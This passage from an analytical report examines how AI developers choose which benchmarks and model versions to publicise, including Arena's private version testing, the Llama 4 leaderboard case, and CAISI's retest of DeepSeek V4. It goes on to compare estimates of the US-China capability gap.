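Kelley and Simmons, the political scientists who studied Doing Business with Doshi, have also looked at how such rankings influence states more generally. They call them global performance indicators, meaning public, regularly repeated scores that compare states. In *Politics by Number* (2015), they examined the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which grades governments on their efforts against it. They found that a country was more likely to make trafficking a crime once it appeared in the report, and also if the department had put it on a watch list.

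A new criminal law is a real change of policy, but it does not prove that fewer people were trafficked. Embarrassment was also not the only pressure, because American law allows the government to withhold some aid from countries with the lowest grade. In addition, the State Department did not choose countries for the report at random, so those it included may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kelley and Simmons used statistical controls to address this, but controls help only with differences that someone has measured.

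The most useful study for AI is about a ranking of openness. A small British charity, Publish What You Fund, scores aid agencies on how much they disclose about their spending. In *A Race to the Top?* (2019), Dan Honig and Catherine Weaver compared agencies' transparency before and after the charity began to rank them, using data from 2006 to 2013, and conducted more than 150 interviews. They found that the ranking changed agencies' behaviour, chiefly through peer pressure and professional norms among their senior people, even though the charity could not offer money or threaten sanctions. Agencies had to publish more to improve their rank, whereas a Chinese supercomputing centre could expect trouble from publishing.

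### How far the comparison with AI holds

The ranked party in these cases was a government or an institution close to one. In AI it is usually a private company that writes its own report and has something to sell. A national supercomputing centre loses little by staying off a list, while a start-up that hides its best scores loses customers and investors. Commercial pressure should therefore keep AI developers from withholding results the way Chinese supercomputing centres did from the TOP500, at least when those results help to sell a model. Developers have no such commercial reason to publish findings about dangerous abilities or to say which chips they used for training.

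Outsiders can also check far more in AI than in supercomputing. Nobody can run Linpack on LineShine without the operator's consent, but anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3 and repeat Moonshot's tests. Publishing an inflated score for an open-weight model is therefore risky. Outsiders can't repeat tests on a model that a company keeps for its own use, which is the closest AI equivalent of China's unlisted supercomputers.

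The Doing Business affair involved the organisation that did the ranking, and retesting a model does not guard against problems at the organisation that ranks it. When several models are within a point or two of each other on an index such as Artificial Analysis's, a small change in the weights the company gives to the component tests can reorder them, just as a small change in the data moved China seven places in Doing Business.

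Measures of the capability lag between countries have almost the same problem as PISA comparisons that used Shanghai to represent China, because they compare only each country's best models. This is sensible for predicting when a dangerous ability will first appear in China, but it is a poor way to judge how good Chinese models are in general.

Unlike the supercomputing centres, which stopped reporting results, Chinese AI developers have so far kept publishing theirs. When Moonshot published its 35 rows of results in July 2026, American export controls on chips were already in force, and the Global Times had voiced concern that they would be tightened. But Moonshot had more to gain from being seen near the top because a share sale was in prospect.

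## Which capability results developers publish

AI developers that keep publishing results still choose which ones to publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they launched their models in 2025.

### What 139 launches contained

The researchers picked eleven developers that did well on Arena's leaderboard and had models among those the Stanford AI Index considers notable. Four are Chinese: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The other seven are American or European: the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. For each of 139 releases, the researchers read the main announcement and listed its benchmarks by hand. They counted different sizes of one model as a single release and merged trivial variants of a benchmark. One researcher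 sorted the benchmarks by what their creators claimed they measured, and the other two reviewed the categories.

The release announcements studied reported results on 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2 percent) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5 percent) appeared in just one release. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, is a set of problems from a mathematics contest for American high-school students. It appeared in under half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16 percent. Another 27 releases reported no benchmarks.

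Someone comparing two companies' models will therefore often find few tests in common. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, since a developer that looks for tests on which its model leads will end up with an unusual list. But the lists may also differ because the dataset includes models that generate images, audio and video, which can't be given the same tests as a coding model. Baack and colleagues also recorded only what developers displayed, so they can't tell whether a developer hid a bad score or never ran the test. In Dye's theory, the same uncertainty lets a manager with bad news stay silent.

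Some findings suggest that developers choose tests for publicity. Humanity's Last Exam is a popular benchmark made up of very hard expert questions. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29 percent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60 percent of the exam's appearances in the dataset came after that report. Developers also helped create 36 of the benchmarks they tested their own models on, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks.

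Developers also label benchmarks inconsistently. LiveCodeBench is a test of coding, but only 53.7 percent of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French company Mistral have all listed it under reasoning. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias, misuse or safety. Developers usually cover those topics in model cards, which Baack and colleagues did not study.

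### Do Chinese developers choose differently?

The researchers ranked benchmarks by a popularity score, √(developers × releases). A benchmark that four developers use in 25 releases scores 10, while one that a single developer uses in 25 releases scores 5. This keeps a company that launches many models from dominating the ranking. These are the ranks of the five benchmarks that reached the top three in any of the four groups:

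| Benchmark | Tests | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |

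Western developers prefer science and image benchmarks and Chinese developers prefer coding and broad exams, but this difference may reflect whether the models are closed or open-weight rather than where they were developed. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so grouping models by country produces largely the same groups as sorting them by openness. The top three benchmarks for Western developers are identical to those for closed models, and the top three for Chinese developers are identical to those for open-weight models. A fairer comparison would set Chinese open-weight models against those of Meta and Mistral. Baack and colleagues don't report that comparison, though their public dataset includes the information needed to make it.

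The largest gap, on MMMU, may have a technical cause, since the test requires models to process images and DeepSeek's best-known models of 2025 handled only text.

The two groups also share many benchmarks. Of the benchmarks in Western announcements, 70.3 percent were used by only one Western developer; the Chinese figure is 64.7 percent. These and related percentages imply that the seven Western developers used 128 benchmarks in total and the four Chinese developers used 167. Since the combined list has 231 benchmarks, both groups must have used 64 of them, which is half of the Western list. The longer Chinese list does not necessarily reflect a national habit, because a developer that releases many models has more occasions to cite a test.

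Among benchmarks published in 2025, those that Western developers chose also had a larger share of authors working in industry (64.5 percent) than those that Chinese developers chose (46.2 percent). If company-made tests are more likely to make companies' models look good, this is a larger problem in the West.

None of this amounts to evidence of national framing. The dataset covers a single year, so nobody can use it to check whether developers changed their choices after DeepSeek R1 or a new export rule. Nor does it record which rivals a developer put in its table, or whether the announcement mentioned a country. (Relying on one annotator is a smaller weakness, since it affects the categories and not the counts.)

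### Many versions, one published score

On a leaderboard, a developer can choose among versions of its model as well as among tests. Singh and colleagues, whose experiment with two identical models produced a 17-point difference by luck, also studied how often companies choose among versions. They combined records of about two million Arena contests with about 5,800 they collected from the live site between January and March 2025. The collected data included anonymous models' answers about their own identity, which the researchers used to trace private versions to companies.

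Singh and colleagues found 27 private model versions from Meta and 10 from Google on Arena's main leaderboard. Including the vision leaderboard brings Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. A company could test each version under an alias, see the score privately and withdraw it, while the public saw only the version the company released.

Testing several versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishing only the best score can help a company even if the versions are about equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two candidates for the same Cohere model, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, and nine other models ranked between them.

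The likely gain from testing 27 versions depends on how much their scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. Singh and colleagues simulated the process but give two different results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These imply standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points. Arena replied that the researchers had picked the variation arbitrarily. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of only 5 points.

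If a developer tests 27 versions of a model and publishes only the best score, the expected gain is about 10 points when the scores have a standard deviation of 5, and about 54 points when it is 27. The best American and Chinese models were 39 points apart in March 2026, so the smaller gain is about a quarter of that gap and the larger one exceeds it.

Much of the disagreement is about which score differences between versions to count. A standard deviation of 5 points is about what chance alone would produce among identical models after 3,000 votes each, so Arena's estimate seems to include only luck, which fresh votes remove. Singh and colleagues also counted real differences in how much voters like each version. Arena doesn't consider those a distortion, because it thinks a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model. That is reasonable as long as the developer then releases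 the winning version.

Arena also responded that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. The margins of error of Cohere's two identical models did overlap, as Arena pointed out, but a company that can keep the higher score still benefits from the error.

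The timing of some results suggests that commercial rivalry was enough to lead developers to test several versions of a model in parallel. A Google model took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google took it back with another model the next day. Singh and colleagues doubt that a company could do this without parallel testing. Both companies are American, and the contest took place two months before DeepSeek R1 prompted national comparisons at the White House.

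### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, in April 2025, shortly after testing its 27 private versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, reported an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick in the launch text, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes. Al-Dahle attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". The Maverick that people could download was a different model.

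Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental model to please human voters. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for the public to inspect.

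Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted, despite its title, that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta said it tries out many versions. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the Financial Times that results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to found a start-up and had other complaints about Meta's AI work, but his account of the benchmarks fits what Arena found.

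The drop to 32nd place makes the released model look worse than it was, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 the group was tracking at the time.

Meta may have felt some national pressure. DeepSeek had alarmed American investors less than three months earlier, and a Chinese company was now challenging Meta's position as the best-known developer of open-weight models. But losing that position would have hurt Meta commercially whatever the challenger's nationality. LeCun didn't cite China as a reason in the remarks The Decoder reported.

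### Arena's rules now

Arena has since changed its rules, but it has not made the changes Singh and colleagues wanted most, which were to publish the score of every version a company tests and to set a public limit on the number of versions, such as three at a time. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several anonymous versions, within the limits of Arena's system. Arena shares the results privately, and a developer can withdraw a version before its score stabilizes.

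The main change is that if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena labels its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena, then called LMArena, introduced the label on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Under an earlier rule in its *Leaderboard Policy*, scores got a similar mark only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

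Another rule addresses the substitution in the Llama 4 case. A developer that wants a model's score on the leaderboard before the model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and release versions are identical, and Arena removes the score if they differ. This rule was in force by April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. A developer can't stop Arena's test of a public model once it has started, and Arena publishes the result.

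Fresh votes remove the part of a score that came from luck, but they don't reveal how many versions a company tried, so outsiders can't work out how much each country's developers gained by choosing among versions. The current policy also admits only models that are available worldwide, which excludes any that a company offers only in its home country.

### Do models do better on the tests that developers report?

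If developers train for the benchmarks they advertise, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties together. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, funded the work and employed two of the five researchers.

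The researchers classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had ever reported a score on it. Unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks created since 2024. They then compared the nine remaining reported benchmarks with the ten unreported ones that had the most data, estimating each model's capability separately from each group. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, then repeated the estimates with other anchors.

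Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. Leading models improve by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, so the difference equals two to three months of progress. The researchers then split the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance would produce such a difference. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on the anchor and averaged 0.22, meaning that random splits gave a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time. That is too often to count as evidence that developers had optimised for the tests or reported them strategically.

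However, with only 19 benchmarks, the test could miss a real effect, and even a small effect would matter for national comparisons. Estimates of Kimi K3's lag behind the American frontier ran from 1.2 to 5.3 months. If training for well-known tests gained developers in one country two or three months and those in the other nothing, the published lag could be badly wrong. Ho and colleagues didn't analyse American and Chinese models separately, so their result neither supports nor excludes this.

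Ho and colleagues' finding is compatible with what Singh and colleagues found, because the two groups looked for different things. Ho's group used Epoch's own tests and results from many outside sources, so a poor score could enter their data even if the developer had left it out of its launch table. Their definition of a reported benchmark also ignores what each developer chooses to report at each launch. If OpenAI reports a benchmark once and Meta never does, it counts as reported for both. They did not include Arena's ratings among their benchmarks, and they avoided models heavily tuned for one test. Meta could therefore send a special version to Arena while the public Maverick did equally well on reported and unreported benchmarks.

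Another limitation is that the method can detect only gains that some models make and others don't. If training for a benchmark raised every model's score on it by the equivalent of the same increase in capability, the statistical fit would rate the benchmark as easier and leave the capability estimates unchanged.

Ho and colleagues found that companies' models have different strengths. Anthropic's Claude models beat the method's predictions on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and fell short on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A developer can therefore make its model look good with honest scores by choosing which benchmarks to report, without training for any of them. This may explain part of the variety that Baack and colleagues found.

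### Which rivals a launch names

Developers also choose which models to compare their own with, and they did so selectively before the contest with China drew much attention. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) examined several American launches. When Anthropic introduced Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with GPT-4 using scores that OpenAI had published in March 2023. OpenAI had since released better versions, including GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan had scores for both. Anthropic did mention higher GPT-4 results in a footnote.

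When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it reported that the model scored 88.7 percent on MMLU, a broad exam, when allowed to reason step by step. The rival models' scores came from tests without step-by-step reasoning, which gave GPT-4o an advantage. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2 percent. OpenAI disclosed its own method in a caption but did not make clear that the rivals were tested differently. It also included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four. Chan thought the specific claims about scores in such announcements were almost always correct, even when the overall impression was misleading.

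By April 2025, Meta had a Chinese competitor, DeepSeek, as well as American ones. In the passage that Willison quotes, Al-Dahle wrote that Meta's Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and that it matched DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters (the part of a model that works on each piece of text). DeepSeek v3 was an obvious choice for comparison, since customers could download it instead of Maverick. For a larger model still in training, Al-Dahle named only American rivals, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though he didn't mention any country in the passage.

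Kimi K3 did not beat Claude Fable 5 on most rows of Moonshot's launch table, so Moonshot evidently did not limit the table to wins over the best American models. Publishing the other results may still have been good marketing, because a cheaper model that anyone can download looks attractive if it comes close to the most expensive ones.

Moonshot's announcement named no country either, so neither text used the language of national competition that OpenAI and Google had used with the US government. Three American launches and one Chinese launch are too few to show how developers in either country usually behave. Comparing a Chinese developer's announcement for domestic readers with its English version would be more informative, because the model and its scores are the same in both.

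## How outside retests change the reported gap between countries

Developers choose which tests to report, and an outside retest can show how much that choice matters. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published the best-documented retest of a Chinese model, an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then DeepSeek's newest open-weight model. V4 looked about two months behind the best American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks.

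### Nine benchmarks, three of which made the difference

CAISI ran V4 on its own cloud servers and tested it on nine benchmarks in five domains. These are the scores, in percent, of V4 and three American models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its smaller, cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
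| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

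In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI wrote the benchmark itself and has not published the tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which owns the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, calls the set CAISI used "semi-private" because a few outside organisations may have seen it.

V4 and Opus 4.6 had nearly equal averages on six of the nine benchmarks, at 87.8 percent for V4 and 87.2 percent for Opus. V4's entire deficit came from the other three, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where it averaged 41 percent and Opus averaged 56 percent.

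CAISI committed to the whole suite in advance, so it did not add tests after seeing V4 fail them. It was more selective in presenting the results. One chart sets the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported beside only those from CAISI's suite on which V4 lagged. V4's win over Opus in mathematics appears only in the full table.

The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores, not DeepSeek's own claim. In its technical report, DeepSeek wrote that V4 trailed the leading models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The developer's estimate and the American government's therefore differed by two to five months. DeepSeek had also volunteered that it was behind, which a company exaggerating for its country's sake had no need to do. The admission was not widely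 repeated. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly on par with current American models.

### From scores to months

CAISI combined the scores using a simpler version of the item response theory that Epoch uses for its index. Epoch fits a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, whereas CAISI fits a difficulty for each task and gives all tasks the same slope. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task therefore depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI then weighted the five domains equally, and did the same for the benchmarks within each domain.

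On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1260, Opus 4.6 has 999, V4 has 800 and GPT-5.4 mini has 749. CAISI says that a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 multiplies its odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. (In July CAISI described the scale as 400 points for a tenfold change, which makes the factor 14.) GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving, and about 60 percent of those that V4 solves one time in ten. On tasks that V4 nearly always solves, a user would hardly notice the difference.

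GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, performed about as well as V4, which puts V4 eight months behind. It could have looked only two months behind because Opus 4.6 was about two months old, but V4 scored 200 points below Opus 4.6, and the American frontier had taken six months to gain those points. The frontier then gained another 260 points between February and April. At that pace, the same 200-point deficit would have amounted to about two months, so the number of months a given point gap represents can vary widely.

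Item response theory has its own difficulties when applied to AI benchmarks. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that statisticians built the standard tools for human exams, which have many test-takers and relatively few questions. AI benchmarks test few models on far more questions, and the models' abilities may cluster together. CAISI's chart used only 35 models.

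A single ability number also hides uneven strengths. Because V4 is rated 200 points below Opus 4.6, the method predicts that Opus will score higher on all nine benchmarks, but V4 scored higher on four. Most of those margins are small, and the mathematics tests are so easy for both models that they barely distinguish them. Still, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, makes a reasonable case for fitting four abilities per model instead of one, since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. Plain averages aren't obviously better. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found that explicit statistical models give evaluators useful information about uncertainty and question difficulty that simpler methods miss.

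### Selective reporting or training on the test?

A retest can come out worse than the developer's report because the developer misreported its scores. CAISI largely ruled this out by rerunning GPQA-Diamond and getting the result DeepSeek had reported. The more plausible suspicions are that DeepSeek left out tests on which V4 did badly, or that V4 had seen public benchmark questions during training. In the first case, V4 would do badly on tests that DeepSeek could have run but didn't publish. In the second, it would do better on public tests than on private ones of the same kind.

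The evidence that DeepSeek hid bad results is weak. V4's report included none of the three benchmarks on which the model fell well behind, but DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, and the ARC Prize Foundation controls the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The third benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, is a set of 285 hard puzzles about breaking into computer programs. CAISI built it from a platform run by Arizona State University and by July was describing it as public, but it is unclear whether DeepSeek could have used it in April. V4's score on it is also an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used the statistical model to fill in the rest.

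The scores on the two software benchmarks are evidence against the other suspicion, that DeepSeek trained V4 to an unusual degree on the public test. V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems come from public code repositories, and 16 points behind on PortBench. Training on SWE-Bench could produce that pattern, but GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, has almost the same scores as V4. It scored 73 on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 on PortBench, while V4 scored 74 and 44. V4 equals or beats GPT-5.4 mini on all eight benchmarks for which both have scores, by at most 7 points. If DeepSeek had trained on SWE-Bench unusually heavily, V4 should have done worse on PortBench than an American model with about the same SWE-Bench score, but it did slightly better.

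Either both companies' training had this effect, or PortBench separates strong models from middling ones and SWE-Bench no longer does. The second seems more likely to be the main explanation. But the scores of Anthropic's models also changed by different amounts on the two tests. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, 8 points above the May score for Opus 4.6, but only 61 percent on PortBench, where Opus 4.6 had scored 60. The PortBench score has a standard error of 4 points, so the test could have missed a real improvement.

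In a second case, Z.ai made a bolder claim than Moonshot, placing GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding when it came out in June, but found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench and judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong that January and was planning a second listing in Shanghai, so it had as good a commercial reason as Moonshot to claim that its model was level with the leading American ones. CAISI's assessment contains no evidence of a national motive.

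### Objections to CAISI's method

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench. Its tasks might favour the programming languages or working habits that American developers train for, and DeepSeek can't rerun the test to find out. This matters because CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result. CAISI promised in May to publish a detailed description of PortBench, but its July account was still only a few lines long. The secrecy does serve a purpose, since any developer could train on published tasks. The best reassurance is that other organisations' tests show a similar pattern. V4 fell further behind Opus on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from a private foundation, than it did on PortBench.

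CAISI's check on its own set-up also covers only part of it. Matching DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice exam, shows that CAISI was running the model properly, but not that its agent software, the program that lets a model use tools over many steps, got the best performance from V4. PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond both depend on that software. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings for the model itself, but the same agent software and token limits for every model (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). This makes the comparison even but may suit some models better than others. Such details can affect scores considerably. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July, mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

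CAISI's cost comparison can be criticized for making V4's price advantage look as small as possible, because it compares V4 with the cheapest American alternative. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. A comparison with Opus 4.6, the model DeepSeek's own scores suggest, would probably have made V4 look much cheaper. CAISI responds that buyers should compare models of similar ability, and its ratings of 749 and 800 support pairing V4 with GPT-5.4 mini.

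DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. It left out PortBench because its cost method could not handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because its run of GPT-5.4 mini had technical problems. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had found DeepSeek's models behind on both cost and performance. An agency set on belittling Chinese models would not have published the V4 result, though CAISI might still have chosen the less flattering of two defensible comparisons.

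### What the 2.7 percent measures

A month before CAISI estimated the gap between the United States and China at eight months, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI had announced that it had "effectively closed". The institute's *AI Index Report 2026* put the gap at 2.7 percent as of March. That figure is the 39-point difference between two Arena ratings, divided by the lower rating. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

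The division has no meaning, because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. The stronger model's expected share of the votes depends only on the difference of d points:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating without any change in the models, the difference would still be 39 points and the vote share still 56 percent, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.6 percent. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points, the percentage gap would rise to 8.4 percent.

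Stanford HAI's report gives the best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open-weight model as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another. The figures differ because the first divides the lead by the higher rating and the second by the lower.

The Next Web (2026) then used the percentage in a worse comparison, writing that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in benchmark scores, not Arena ratings. The lead did shrink a great deal on Arena's own scale, so the article was right that the gap had narrowed.

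CAISI's evaluation also includes Opus 4.6 and puts it 199 points above V4, five times the gap on Arena. On both scales, 400 points means a tenfold difference in odds, but the two gaps are not directly comparable because Arena measures the odds of winning a vote and CAISI measures the odds of solving a task. If two models both answer a simple question correctly, they will split the votes about evenly, even if one is much better at harder questions.

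### Why the estimates range from one month to eight

Other estimates from 2026 are just as hard to compare. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, put the gap at 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and at 3 percent in October. The LessWrong essay *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* offers a personal judgment instead of a calculation.

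| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to end of 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on Epoch's index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Best Chinese and American models on Arena | 39 rating points |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 and the leading models | 3 to 6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro and American models, nine benchmarks | 8 months |
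| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models from any country | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* | Kimi K3 and closed models, by judgment | At least 4 months, best guess 6 |
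| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Top Chinese and American models | About 3 percent |

The choice of tasks affects the reported gap most, and an accurate headline could show the same model either ahead or far behind. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that Kimi K3 led Arena's front-end coding board with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631, but solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Some American models solved close to 90 percent.

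The size of the gap also depends on how the scores are weighted. A plain average of CAISI's nine scores puts V4 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6. Averaging within each of the five domains first, and then across them, widens the gap to 7.7 points, because ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond are each the only test in their domain, while the three mathematics tests share one. For its July assessment, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, which tests writing attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. This change, as well as Z.ai's progress, may have contributed to the fall in the reported gap from eight months to six.

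A developer can also raise a score by letting the model run for longer. The LessWrong essay on K3 notes that Moonshot published only scores from the maximum effort setting, where K3 typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol do in similar tests. Those scores are a fair measure of what K3 can do, but a less fair basis for comparing it with a rival that gets the same answer with less computing.

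Even when analysts agree on the scores, they can convert a gap into months in several ways. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 points on its index and by four months. It also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. The two figures differ because the frontier does not advance at a steady rate. For K3, scaling01 looked up the release dates of the American models just above and below it, which produced the ranges in the table. Fitting trend lines through each country's best models instead gave 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 on Epoch's. The scores themselves are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2, which is almost a year of progress at 14 points a year.

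Several of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly, but not exactly, the same as comparing China with the United States. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. On cyber tests alone, the gap is about four to seven months, according to UK AISI and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

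All the lags in months count back to when American models reached the Chinese model's level, so a stronger new American model widens the gap in points without changing the lag. In May CAISI compared only publicly released models. In July it added Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April but not put on general sale. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match it around March 2027, 11 months after its launch, although K3 was only about five months behind by the usual backward measure.

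Release dates also leave out the time a finished model spends inside the company before launch. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. Part of that time can go to safety testing, and scaling01 suggests, without giving data, that more thorough tests by American developers hide about another month of their lead. If that is right, a developer that spends four extra weeks looking for dangerous behaviour makes its country look four weeks less advanced when the lag is measured by release dates.

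## Which safety results appear in model cards

When developers publish safety results, they usually do so in model cards. Baack and colleagues studied release announcements but not model cards. Other researchers have reviewed the cards and similar documents for information ranging from energy use to whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Their findings allow a rough comparison of American, Chinese and European developers.

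### Bias, energy use and other social impacts

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released their models, the earliest from 2018, and 183 later sources, 152 of which came entirely from outsiders. They scored each report on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data labellers and content moderators. A report scored 0 if it omitted the topic, 1 if it mentioned it vaguely, 2 if it gave results but little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand what the developer had done.

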